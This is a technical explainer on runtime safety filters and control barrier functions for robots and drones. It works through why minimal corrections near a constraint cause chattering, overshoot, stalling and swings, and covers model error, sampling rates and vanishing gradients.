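# Oscillation and stalling in runtime safety filters that correct AI actions near constraints

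## What is a runtime safety filter, and what goes wrong near a constraint?

A runtime safety filter sits between a control policy and the machine the policy controls. At every control step, the policy proposes an action, such as a speed or a motor torque. The filter checks the action against a model of a constraint, passes it on if the constraint will hold, and otherwise replaces it with one the model allows. Engineers use filters because they often cannot verify the policy, which may be a large neural network, an elaborate optimizer or a human pilot. The filter is much simpler, and a proof about it can hold for any policy.

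Aerospace engineers call this arrangement run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

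Repeated interventions are harder to handle than a single one. When a policy keeps pressing against the same constraint, the filter has to keep correcting it. The combined system can then shake, swing back and forth or come to a standstill, even if the policy and the filter each work as designed.

### A robot and a wall

For example, a robot drives straight at a wall that is h metres away. It receives a speed command ten times a second and obeys it at once. Its policy commands 1 m/s towards the wall at every step because the goal is on the other side. This command is the nominal action, u, and a is the action that actually reaches the motors.

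The safe set is the set of states where h is at least zero, and its boundary is h = 0. A filter succeeds if the system stays in the safe set whenever it starts there, a property called forward invariance. Distance alone works as h here only because this robot stops instantly. Hobbs and colleagues give the counterexample of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but is not safe. For a vehicle with real brakes, h has to be something like the distance minus the braking distance.

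When should the filter step in? Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the oldest answer to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s: the set is invariant exactly when h never decreases on the boundary. The condition gives no warning, since it asks nothing of the robot until the robot touches the wall. A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h with a rule that extends the condition to the whole safe set. In its simplest form the rule is

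dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where the barrier gain α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the wall h may fall quickly, close to it only slowly, and at the wall not at all. The robot's h falls at the speed a, so the rule becomes a ≤ α·h. With α = 2 per second, the robot may keep its 1 m/s until it is half a metre away. From there the limit shrinks with the distance, and the robot creeps up on the wall: 18 cm away after half a second, less than 1 cm after two seconds. With α = 10 it would run at full speed until the last 10 cm.

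The rule also applies to a robot that has crossed the boundary. If h is −0.05 m, the right-hand side is positive and the robot must back away at 0.1 m/s or more. Ames and colleagues consider this a practical advantage because noise and modelling errors push real systems out of the safe set.

A digital controller holds each action for a whole step, so it needs the rule in steps:

h⁺ ≥ (1 − γ)·h

Here h⁺ is the value of h after the step, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining margin that one step may use. For the wall robot, α = 2 per second and steps of 0.1 s give γ = 0.2.

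### The smallest correction

Usually many actions satisfy the rule. A projection filter picks the one closest to the nominal action, which leaves the policy as much say as safety permits. It needs to know how the action changes h, and the usual shortcut is a linearized constraint model, h⁺ ≈ h + g·a. The vector g has one entry for each component of the action, and each entry gives the change in h per unit of that component. (If h would also drift with no action at all, a drift term joins the sum.) At every step the filter then solves a small optimization problem:

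minimize |a − u|² subject to g·a + γ·h ≥ 0

With one constraint and no limits on the action, the answer fits on a line:

a = u + λ·g, where λ = max(0, −(g·u + γ·h) / |g|²)

The bracket g·u + γ·h is the slack that the nominal action would leave. If it is positive or zero, λ is zero and the action passes unchanged. If it is negative, the filter moves the action along g, the direction that raises h fastest, just far enough to make up the shortfall. Dividing by |g|², the squared length of g, converts the shortfall in h into a change in the action.

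For the wall robot, g is −0.1, because each 1 m/s of speed brings it 0.1 m closer to the wall per step. At h = 0.3 the slack is −0.1 + 0.06 = −0.04, so λ = 4 and the correction is −0.4 m/s. The robot continues at 0.6 m/s, the same speed the continuous rule allows.

In this idealized example, the robot slows to a halt without oscillating. The applied speed is the smaller of 1 and 2h, which changes without a jump. The main safety theorem that Ames and colleagues state also requires the controller to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state changes the action by at most a proportional amount. The theorem does not cover a command that jumps back and forth near the boundary, so a designer who sees this chattering can no longer cite the proof as it stands.

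### Families of filter

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) applied the projection formula to the output of a neural network policy and called it a safety layer. They let an agent act at random for 1,000 episodes per task, then trained a second network on the logs to predict g from the state, instead of writing down equations of motion. Their rule corresponds to γ = 1, so an action passes if the predicted next state is still within the limit. Such a filter would not correct the wall robot's actions until the last 10 cm, and would then halt it within two steps. A body with inertia cannot stop that abruptly, so they set their limits slightly short of the real boundary. They also assumed that at most one constraint is active at a time. In their simulated tasks, the agent never broke a constraint during training.

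CBF filters use the same projection but get g from a model of the robot's motion and geometry. The one-line formula can't handle several constraints or motor limits, so a numerical solver finds the closest allowed action at each step, though sometimes no allowed action exists.

A predictive filter predicts where a proposed action would lead, then searches for a sequence of further actions that ends, within a fixed number of steps, in a region already known to be safe (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023, *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*). If no such sequence exists, the filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that allows one. This method doesn't need a ready-made safe set, but it requires more computation while the robot runs.

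A switching filter applies either the policy's action or that of a backup controller, such as the F-16's roll and pull-up, never a blend of the two. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule for one common version, model predictive shielding. At each update, the filter simulates the policy for one interval and the backup after that. If the whole simulated path stays safe and ends in a region where the backup can hold the system, the policy keeps control for the interval. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

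Suppose the wall robot's backup is "reverse at 0.5 m/s", and the filter accepts the policy's action whenever the next h is at least zero. (This is cruder than the full shielding test, but it switches in the same way.) From h = 0.12, the robot drives forward to 0.02. Another forward step would cross the boundary, so the backup reverses the robot to 0.07. A forward step would still cross the boundary, so the backup reverses it again to 0.12, where forward is allowed and the cycle restarts. The robot jerks forward once and back twice every 0.3 seconds for as long as the policy keeps commanding it forward. If the backup were "stop", the robot would stay at 0.02.

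Kim and colleagues use the term filter-inactive set for the states in which a filter does not change the nominal action. For the wall robot, this set is h ≥ 0.5 under the projection filter and h ≥ 0.1 under the switching filter. The edge of this set matters more for oscillation than h = 0 does, because the filter turns on and off there.

### Filters on instruction-following robots

CBF filters now run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter to π0.5, a widely used model of this kind, without retraining it. A separate vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the way, depth cameras locate it, and h measures the gap between an ellipsoid around the object and another around the robot's gripper. The filter then solves the projection problem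 20 times a second, with a barrier gain of 10, taking 0.356 milliseconds per step. On a benchmark of 1,600 simulated episodes, with the filter correcting only the gripper's position, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 18.7% to 77.9%. Task success rose from 50.9% to 68.1%, partly because the arm no longer knocked obstacles into the objects it had to pick up.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended the design to cover the wrist and forearm and to handle moving obstacles. The share of episodes with a collision fell from 65.62% to 27.27%. The filter corrected about a quarter of all control steps, an average of five corrections a second at 20 steps a second. Because it intervenes so often, unlike the F-16's emergency system, its interaction with the policy shapes much of what the robot does. The policy issues its actions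 in batches of ten and does not observe the corrections until the next batch. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) argues that correcting actions one at a time works poorly for such policies, and it filters each batch as a whole.

### Chattering, swinging, stalling and jitter

Four different faults can look alike to somebody watching a robot misbehave in front of an obstacle.

Chattering is rapid, repeated switching in the applied action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues observe it when the input alternates between the policy's action, which is safe at that moment, and the filter's correction a few steps later. Chattering and constraint violation can each occur without the other. The wall robot with the reversing backup, for example, chatters but never touches the wall.

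A swing across the boundary is a slower movement of the state itself. Suppose the robot's motors take half a second to follow a command. The robot rolls past the boundary, the filter commands it back, it retreats too far, the policy drives it forward again, and the cycle repeats. Every command in this cycle may be smooth. Papers often use "chattering" for both faults, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues apply the word to a drone's visible back-and-forth motion. The distinction matters when choosing a fix, because smoothing the command reduces chattering but adds delay, which can cause a swing.

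A stall is a standstill that the filter itself causes before the system reaches its goal. For example, a robot faces a wall with a gap two metres to the left, and the policy keeps commanding it straight ahead. The filter removes the part of the motion that leads into the wall, which leaves no motion at all, so the robot stands still although a safe route exists. If the wall were endless, standing still would be the right outcome. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) uses the technical name for such standstills, in which "asymptotically stable" means that the system returns to the standstill after a small push.

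A learned policy can produce jitter on its own. It may command 0.9, 1.1 and 0.95 m/s in quick succession in an empty room, and a projection filter will pass all three. The simplest test is to run the same policy where the filter is inactive and see whether the jitter persists. Near the edge of the region where the filter is inactive, though, the policy and the filter both contribute. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that small fluctuations in the state can toggle a constraint on and off there, which turns harmless jitter into large jumps in the command.

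### Why it matters

The most serious problem is that oscillation can violate the constraint the filter is meant to enforce. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that a filter's guarantee depends on a model of the system and a bound on the model's error, which engineers usually fit to data with moderate inputs. Rapid input reversals can excite behaviour absent from that data, so the error bound may no longer hold. Jäger and colleagues add that oscillation wears the actuators, makes motion rough and worsens performance.

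In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree G1 humanoid robot follow a recorded reaching motion that led into a forbidden zone around a basketball, with a CBF filter active. The filter kept pushing the hand out, the hand fell behind the recorded motion, and the policy responded to the growing error by reaching again. With one policy trained without the filter, the robot thrashed so violently that operators had to hit the emergency stop in five of ten trials, and it violated the constraint for an average of 47% of the recorded time. A second policy, also trained without the filter, finished all ten trials on the same task. The thrashing therefore depended on the particular combination of policy and filter, and testing either one alone would not have revealed it.

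Failed tasks are the most common problem, at least on robot arms. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the arm avoided the obstacle but did not finish the task in 1.50% of episodes without a filter and 21.94% with the gripper, wrist and forearm guarded. These figures do not separate arms that stalled from arms that wandered off, but wandering does happen. Hu and colleagues saw their filter lift the arm to heights that were rare in the policy's training data, after which the policy behaved erratically. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) treats this effect as the central problem in filtering vision-language-action models. The fault lies in how the policy behaves in unfamiliar states, and it can leave a task unfinished without any oscillation.

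### How to measure it

Until 2023, researchers mostly described chattering in words and plots. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then proposed numerical measures. Three of these concern the corrections, which are the differences between nominal and applied actions: the largest correction, the number of steps on which the correction exceeds a chosen fraction of the applied action, and the overall magnitude of the corrections, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. They measure chattering itself by the norm of the input's rate of change. To compute it, they divide the change in the applied action from each step to the next by the length of the step, then combine the results in the same way. Other papers use total variation, the sum of the absolute changes in the applied action.

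The two filters on the wall robot illustrate what each number measures. The values below follow from the set-up above and cover 30 steps, or three seconds, starting at h = 0.5 for the projection filter and at h = 0.12 for the switching filter with the reversing backup.

| Measure | Projection filter | Switching filter |
|---|---|---|
| Largest correction | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Steps with a correction | 29 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
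| Magnitude of corrections | 4.8 m/s | 6.7 m/s |
| Norm of the input's rate of change | 3.3 m/s² | 65 m/s² |
| Total variation of the input | 1.0 m/s | 28.5 m/s |

Counting corrections makes the smooth filter look worse, because it holds the robot back gently at almost every step and so intervenes more often. Only the measures in the last two rows clearly separate the filters. They can also be computed without a filter, so an engineer can apply them to the bare policy and subtract the policy's own jitter. In a drone experiment by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the rate norm was 2.59 without a filter and 30.26 with a standard predictive filter, so the filter almost certainly caused the shaking.

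These figures don't show whether the machine itself shook, since a heavy body may absorb a rapidly changing command. Mohnot and colleagues therefore also report the acceleration of the error in the joint positions, and others look at jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, which affects both passengers and gearboxes. A low score also doesn't mean that the filter works. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) measured a total variation of zero for one arrangement that smoothed the signal outside the filter. The smoothing had removed the control input from the safety condition, so the filter could no longer influence the vehicle. The vehicle was safe in 0% of runs and overshot the boundary by an average of 176 metres.

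## Why does a minimal correction overshoot when the constraint model is linearized?

The wall robot of the previous section slows to a smooth halt because its filter has the correct value of g, the change in h per unit of action. A real filter uses an estimate of g. A projection filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies its rule, so it leaves no slack while it is active, and any error in the estimate produces an error in h. When an action moves the robot further toward the wall than the model predicts, the robot ends the step closer to the wall than the rule allows, and sometimes past it.

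### The overshoot factor

To keep the sums short, let the action a be the distance the robot moves away from the wall in one step. Driving at the wall at 1 m/s for 0.1 s is then an action of −0.1 m. The true effect of an action is

h⁺ = h + g·a

The filter has an estimate ĝ instead of g, so it enforces

h + ĝ·a ≥ (1 − γ)·h

If the nominal action fails this test, the filter picks the action that makes the two sides equal, a = −γ·h/ĝ. Putting that action into the true equation gives

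h⁺ = (1 − γ·r)·h, where r = g/ĝ

The ratio r is the true effect of an action divided by its modelled effect. The nominal action no longer appears in the equation, so while the filter stays active, γ·r alone determines what the robot does.

| γ·r | Distance from the wall at successive steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 cm | Smooth approach |
| 1.5 | 4, −2, 1, −0.5 cm | Crossings that die out |
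| 2.5 | 4, −6, 9, −13.5 cm | Swings that grow |

The behaviour changes at γ·r = 1, where the robot lands exactly on the boundary in one step, and at γ·r = 2, where it swings back and forth by the same amount forever. A model that overstates the effect of an action (r below 1) only slows the approach.

A filter can therefore tolerate a model that understates the effect by a factor of up to 1/γ. With γ = 0.2, the robot may move five times as far as predicted and still not cross the boundary. With γ = 1, the rule has no decay term and requires only that the next h be at least zero. The smallest correction then puts the predicted next state exactly on the boundary, so any understatement carries the robot over it. The learned safety layer of Dalal and colleagues uses the γ = 1 rule.

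Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, treat γ, which they call s, as a tuning parameter. They recommend small values for systems with noisy measurements or slow actuators, and use 0.05 and 0.1 for a simulated car that updates its steering every 50 milliseconds. On a real electric motor, they varied γ from 0.2 to 1, and smaller values made the filter intervene earlier and more smoothly. They did not vary the error of the motor model, so the test supports the claim about smoothness but not the tolerance of 1/γ.

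### A worked example

In a calculated example, suppose an engineer calibrates the filter on thick carpet, where the wheels slip and the robot covers only 4 cm of every 10 cm commanded. The robot then drives on a hard floor and covers the full 10 cm, so g = 1, ĝ = 0.4 and r = 2.5. The filter uses γ = 1, the policy commands −0.10 m at every step, and the robot starts 4 cm from the wall.

| Step | h before (m) | Applied action (m) | Predicted next h (m) | Actual next h (m) |
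|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | −0.100 (nominal) | 0 | −0.060 |
| 2 | −0.060 | +0.150 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.090 | −0.100 (nominal) | 0.050 | −0.010 |
| 4 | −0.010 | +0.025 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.015 | −0.038 | 0 | −0.023 |
| 6 | −0.023 | +0.056 | 0 | 0.034 |
| 7 | 0.034 | −0.084 | 0 | −0.051 |

At every corrected step, the filter's model predicts that the robot will land exactly on the boundary, but the robot crosses to the other side. Each swing in steps 4 to 7 is 1.5 times as large as the one before.

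The swings can't grow without limit, because the filter switches off once the robot is more than 4 cm from the wall. Beyond that distance, the robot follows the policy's own command, which moves it only 10 cm per step. The robot therefore stays between 6 cm past the wall and 9 cm in front of it. In general, the deepest crossing is |u|·(g − ĝ/γ), and it occurs when the filter only just lets a nominal action through. The motion never settles into a regular cycle, because any repeating pattern would include corrected steps, and each of those makes a small deviation 1.5 times as large.

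With a smaller γ, the safety guarantee holds despite the same faulty model. At γ = 0.2, γ·r is 0.5, so the filter steps in 20 cm from the wall, and the robot then halves its distance at each step without crossing. With a correct model, the filter would have stepped in at 50 cm, so the error removes 30 cm of early warning.

### A perfect model with slow updates

A filter can overshoot in the same way even if its model has no error. The continuous rule limits the wall robot's speed to α·h. A digital controller computes this limit once and holds the speed for the whole step, of length T, while the true limit shrinks as the robot approaches. Over one step the robot covers T·α·h, which gives

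h⁺ = (1 − α·T)·h

So the product α·T plays the role of γ·r. When it exceeds 1, the robot overshoots, and when it exceeds 2, the swings grow. With α = 2 per second and T = 0.1 s, the product is 0.2, well below 1. With α = 25 per second, it is 2.5, and even with a perfect model the robot goes through the same distances as in the table above. If the model is also wrong, the two errors multiply, and a smooth approach requires α·T·r ≤ 1.

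A large barrier gain thus needs faster updates. The robot-arm filter of Hu and colleagues, with a gain of 10 and 20 updates a second, has α·T = 0.5. By this formula it could tolerate a gripper that moves up to twice as far as its model predicts, provided the arm carries out each command within the step. (Slow motors break that assumption and lower the limit.)

*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that the continuous guarantee would require a computer to solve the projection problem infinitely fast. In practice, the filter certifies the action for the instant of measurement, not for the interval that follows. Rules written for discrete steps avoid this gap at the sampling instants, but they usually make the projection a nonlinear problem that is harder to solve in real time. Engineers therefore use the continuous rule at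 a high update rate.

Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024) show how the two rules are related in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*. They start from a condition on the value of h at the next sample. Predicting that value with the simplest numerical method and a linear approximation of h gives the ordinary continuous rule, with γ/T in place of α. Their definition also requires that one step use no more than the remaining margin. For a linear rule, this means γ ≤ 1, or α·T ≤ 1, the same limit as in the wall example.

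Shortening the step helps an engineer tell slow updates from a wrong model. With α fixed at 25 and a perfect model, halving T lowers αT to 1.25, and the crossings die out. But with γ fixed at 1 and the carpet model, halving T leaves the factor at −1.5, so the robot keeps swinging, half as far and twice as often. In a simulation from *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025), a filter that was still learning the system's parameters chattered near the boundary because an internal variable could jump between zero and one within a single step. A shorter step eliminated the chatter.

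### Bias and curvature

Some model errors move the robot's resting place without making it swing. Suppose the floor slopes, and the robot rolls b = 5 mm closer to the wall at every step regardless of the command. If the filter's model leaves this out but has the right value of g, then

h⁺ = (1 − γ)·h − b

The robot settles at h = −b/γ, where h no longer changes. This is 5 mm past the boundary with γ = 1 and 25 mm past it with γ = 0.2. A small γ therefore magnifies a constant bias, even though it protects against an understated effect, as shown earlier. An engineer who knows b can move the resting place back to the boundary by adding b to the right-hand side of the filter's rule. An understated effect needs a different remedy, because a fixed offset doesn't change the factor 1 − γ·r.

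Curvature usually acts like a bias. A linearized model assumes that h changes in proportion to the action and ignores the second-order term, which grows with the square of the action. This term is zero for a flat wall. Suppose instead that the robot drives along the inside of a circular fence with radius R = 2 m. A step of length s tangent to the fence brings the robot closer to it by about s²/(2R), but the linear model predicts no change in distance. For a 10 cm step, the difference is 2.5 mm. With γ = 0.2, the robot ends up circling 1.25 cm outside the fence.

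Near a round pillar, the same error makes the linear model conservative, because a straight step along the tangent leads away from the pillar. This holds for a robot that moves in a straight line during each step, but one with momentum or a turning radius can curve towards the pillar between updates.

### What sampled-data theory adds

Control theorists have studied these errors in sampled-data control, where the machine moves continuously but the controller acts only at intervals. Some results allow small violations. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that for any chosen enlargement of the safe set, the state stays inside the enlarged set if the error from holding old measurements is small enough. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) develops a similar notion, practical safety, for controllers that rely on approximate step-by-step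 models. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, instead derive an upper limit on the step length that keeps the system safe.

Other methods keep the original safe set and tighten the rule by a margin, and a larger margin gives up more usable space. Tan and colleagues add a buffer δ to the required next value of h, at least as large as the greatest possible change in h during one step. For a robot approaching a wall with a top speed of 1 m/s, the smallest such buffer is 10 cm. The robot then comes to rest δ/γ from the wall, or half a metre when γ = 0.2. In their simulation of a body moving towards a position limit, they set δ to 0.01, although the theorem requires at least 0.2 for the initial speed of 2 and the step of 0.1. The body still stayed safe. The required buffer is sufficient but far from necessary,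 and designers who find it too restrictive may well use a smaller one that the proof doesn't cover.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, found a much smaller margin by bounding only the curvature. In the notation used here, their rule at each sample is

dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)·h + ½·T·η

where γ is at most 1 and η bounds how quickly dh/dt can fall during the step. The first term is the familiar rule with α = γ/T. The second makes up for the worst curvature error, since a rate that falls by η per second costs ½·T²·η of distance over the step. The proof shows that h then stays at or above zero throughout the step, and not just at its end.

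The margin excludes a strip of width T²·η/(2γ) along the boundary. For the circular fence, where η is 0.5 m/s², the strip is 1.25 cm wide, the same distance by which the uncorrected robot strayed outside. For the flat wall, which has no curvature, the width is zero. Earlier methods instead guaranteed that the continuous rule would hold at every moment of the step, which requires excluding a strip whose width shrinks only in proportion to T. That strip is 10 cm wide even at the flat wall.

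Breeden and colleagues compared the strips that different margins exclude near the constraint boundary for a simulated wheeled robot. With steps of 0.1 s, the strip was at least 0.53 units of h wide under the best proportional margin and 0.013 under the curvature margin. With steps of 0.01 s, the widths were 0.053 and 0.00013. A margin from earlier work was 10⁴² units for the longer step because its formula grows exponentially. Under three of the seven margins, the robot turned away from its target, and only the curvature margins let it through a corridor 0.3 units wide.

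A tighter rule can also leave the filter with no allowed action. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, extended the curvature margin to systems with momentum. In their simulation, which used steps of 0.1 s, a robot had five seconds to get around a circular obstacle and reach a target behind it. When the robot started heading straight at the obstacle, or 15 degrees off, the ordinary rule let it cut into the obstacle. The corrected rule prevented this, but at all four headings they tested, the filter eventually had no action that satisfied the safety rule, the deadline and the motor limits together.

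The remedy was a slack variable that loosens the rule when necessary, until it requires only that the constrained quantity stay at or above zero. With it, the robot reached the target safely from every heading. The slack moves the filter towards γ = 1 when space is tight. The proof still holds because it assumes an exact model. With an understated ĝ, however, the filter would lose its tolerance for that error when space is tight, which is when the tolerance matters most.

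Curvature margins in general have this limitation, because they cover what happens between samples but not a wrong value of g. Tan and colleagues allow for prediction error by adding another term, m, which bounds the gap between predicted and actual h and may depend on the action. In the carpet example, the gap is 0.6 times the size of the action. If m is set to that value, the test becomes the exact rule for any motion towards the wall, and the robot no longer crosses. However, the 0.6 is hard to know in advance.

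### Learned gradients

When a neural network supplies ĝ, nobody knows the error in advance, and it varies from state to state. With several action components, ĝ can also point in the wrong direction. Repeating the derivation for the projection filter gives

h⁺ = (1 − γ·r)·h + (g − r·ĝ)·u, where r = g·ĝ/|ĝ|²

The first term is the overshoot factor again. The second is the part of the nominal action's effect that the filter's model misses, and it acts like a bias. If ĝ has the right length but points 20 degrees off, and the policy drives straight at the wall, a robot with γ = 0.2 ends up sliding along the boundary about 6 cm past it. If ĝ is off by more than 90 degrees, r is negative, and a correction outside the safe set pushes the robot further out.

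Dalal and colleagues assumed that an action's effect on the constraint is nearly linear and shows up within one or a few steps. They tested this in four simulated tasks, two with a ball whose speed the agent sets and two with a spaceship that it steers by thrust. They recorded no violations in any of the ten training runs per task, but they counted a violation only at the real edge of the allowed region. The filter's limits were inside that edge, by 0.1 units in the ball tasks, where the region was one unit wide, and by 0.05 units from the walls in the spaceship tasks. A filter that swung back and forth across its own limit by 0.06 units, as in the worked example, would have had no violations on the ball tasks. Their main results are rewards and violation counts, neither of which would reveal such swings.

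They also found that the network predicted the constraint better, but the safety layer performed worse, when they collected training data by repeating one random action throughout each episode instead of drawing a new one at every step. A likely reason is that a repeated action is easy to infer from the ball's motion, so the network can predict the next distance without learning how a different action would change it. The prediction error measures how well the network predicts h⁺, but the filter depends on the slope. A better test of ĝ is to change the action in a given state and compare the predicted change in h with the real one, especially near the boundary. Their training episodes also ended at the first violation, so the network had no examples from outside the real boundary, where it would have to guide a recovery.

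The same safety layer did less well in a later test on simulated driving by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*SafeRL-Kit*, 2022). On a task with a speed limit of 1.5 m/s, the car broke the limit on an average of 76 steps per episode, with episodes lasting at most 500 steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the error of the linear approximation and to corrections that look only one step ahead. However, their constraint signal was 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one, while Dalal and colleagues used a distance that changes smoothly. A straight line fits a sudden jump badly, so the result is stronger evidence against linearizing a binary signal than against linearizing a distance.

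Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, use a similar correction for a simulated four-legged robot. Their h is a learned prediction of whether the robot will stay upright over a short horizon, and they linearize it around the proposed action. They note that the approximation gets worse the further the safe action is from the proposed one, so the largest corrections are the least reliable. They warn that a mismatch between the simulator's physics and the real robot can also make the direction of the correction inconsistent. To avoid this, they train a second version of the network that takes the action as an input and learns its effect from recorded transitions.

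Ju and colleagues train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ to detect unfamiliar states. This disagreement, σ, rose on terrain outside the training data. As σ rises, the filter makes a smaller correction, because it divides the shortfall by |ĝ|² + σ²/λₛ instead of |ĝ|², where the constant λₛ sets the penalty for relaxing the rule. In the worked example, if σ were large enough to double the denominator, γ·r would fall from 2.5 to 1.25. The swings would die out, but the robot would come to rest 4 cm past the wall because the weaker correction no longer cancels the policy's command in time. Ju and colleagues report that their complete method kept the robot upright more often than a standard learned barrier. They did not measure oscillation, and falls on rough ground do not show how closely the robot kept to its constraint.

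## What happens when the constraint gradient vanishes, jumps or conflicts with another?

A filter with the correct g can still fail if the action has almost no effect on h in some states, if the effect changes abruptly from one state to the next, or if two constraints require opposite corrections.

### Dividing by a small number

The projection filter divides the shortfall in h by |g|, so a small |g| leads to a large correction. If the wall robot's wheels slipped so badly that |g| fell from 0.1 to 0.01, a shortfall of 4 cm would require a correction of 4 m/s instead of 0.4 m/s. When g is zero, the action no longer affects whether the rule is met, so the filter passes every action if the rule is already met and has no correction that works otherwise.

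Inertia is a common reason for g to be zero. Suppose the action sets the robot's acceleration instead of its speed. The distance to the wall then changes at the current speed, whatever the action is, and the action appears only in the second derivative of h. The relative degree is the number of times one has to differentiate h before the action appears. It is one for the original robot and two for the robot with inertia. If the relative degree is two everywhere, engineers can use a high-order CBF, which applies the CBF rule a second time, to dh/dt + α·h. This method doesn't work if the relative degree varies from state to state.

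For example, the robot is in a corridor with walls one metre to either side of the middle. Its position is p, its speed is v, and the designer limits both with one smooth function, h = 1 − p² − v². Then

dh/dt = −2·p·v − 2·v·a

The effect of the action is −2v, which is zero whenever the robot is stationary. In the calculation below, the robot starts at rest against the wall, the policy always commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² towards the wall, α is 2 per second and the filter updates every 0.1 s.

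| Step | h before | Speed before (m/s) | Effect of the action | Applied action (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.00 (nominal) |
| 2 | −0.020 | 0.100 | −0.20 | −1.21 |
| 3 | −0.018 | −0.021 | +0.04 | +1.00 (nominal) |
| 4 | −0.030 | 0.079 | −0.16 | −1.39 |
| 5 | −0.030 | −0.060 | +0.12 | +1.00 (nominal) |
| 6 | −0.026 | 0.040 | −0.08 | −1.65 |

When the robot is at a standstill, the filter allows the push. By the next sample the robot is moving outwards, and the correction has to be large because the action still has little effect on h. The correction reverses the robot, the rule then permits the nominal action again, and the cycle repeats with the robot about a centimetre past the wall, even though the model is exact.

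*Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* (Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés, 2023) proves that for a single smooth control barrier function (CBF) h, the corrected action can be discontinuous only at boundary states where the action has no effect on h and h would not change by itself. Tuning the barrier gain or choosing a different h for the same safe set does not change these states, because they depend only on the set's shape. Every bounded safe set also contains states where the action has no effect on h, because a smooth h has a maximum inside the set, where its gradient is zero.

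In their corridor robot example, the correction near the wall jumps between 0 and 1 m/s² when the policy commands zero, which a motor can handle. In their other example, the actuator's force is proportional to v², as with an air brake, so the braking command needed at the boundary is roughly 1/v², or 100 units at 0.1 m/s and 10,000 at 0.01 m/s. The filter already makes the smallest safe correction, so if that correction grows without limit, no bounded controller can keep the system in this safe set, and the designer has to choose a different one.

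### Tests on a small drone

Brunke and colleagues tested this failure in their 2024 study of discrete-time filters. They restricted a 33-gram drone, the Crazyflie 2.1, to vertical motion. Cameras measured its height, and the filter set its thrust every 0.167 seconds. The safe set was an oval in height and vertical speed, covering heights from about 0.25 to 2 metres and speeds up to 0.5 m/s. The drone started in a hover at 1.25 metres, and the policy then held the thrust 5% below hover thrust, so it sank towards the floor.

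They compared the standard filter with three modifications:

- The penalty filter adds a cost for departing from a backup action, here hover thrust. The cost is divided by the square of the action's effect on h, so the backup dominates as the effect approaches zero.
- The rotated set turns the oval by 30 degrees in the plane of height and speed, which moves the states of zero effect to places where the policy is harmless.
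- The straight-edged set replaces the oval with five linear constraints, each of which the thrust affects everywhere.

| Filter | Thrust relative to hover, as a share of weight | Original safe set |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5% (constant) | Left |
| Standard | Chattering between −14% and +37% | Left |
| Penalty | Chattering between −0.16% and +2% | Kept |
| Rotated set | No chattering | Kept |
| Straight-edged set | No chattering | Kept, with brief exits from the smaller new set |

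The problem persists even with fast updates. In a simulation with one-millisecond steps, the standard filter turned a constant command of −0.1 into commands between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system again left the safe set.

Each modification has a drawback. The penalty can cause a stall, because a drone that hovers at the edge of the set stays there. A rotated oval may no longer be a valid safe set, so the engineer has to check it again. Using straight edges excluded a large part of the original set. Brunke and colleagues recommend the penalty for systems with too many state variables to work out where the effect vanishes.

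Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2025) later replaced the single CBF with several in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions*. They first showed that, because motors have limits, a filter is useless wherever the effect is so small that even the strongest possible action satisfies the rule, not only where the effect is exactly zero. For the corridor robot at p = 0.9 and v = 0.02 m/s, the rule allows accelerations up to about 8.6 m/s². If the motors can produce only 2 m/s², the filter passes every action.

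To fix this, they build the safe set as the overlap of two ovals, one centred at a positive speed and one at a negative speed. The action has no effect on each oval's h at a different speed, so at least one of the two constraints always limits it. A search samples candidate shapes, rejects those that break this condition or leave no allowed action, and keeps the largest.

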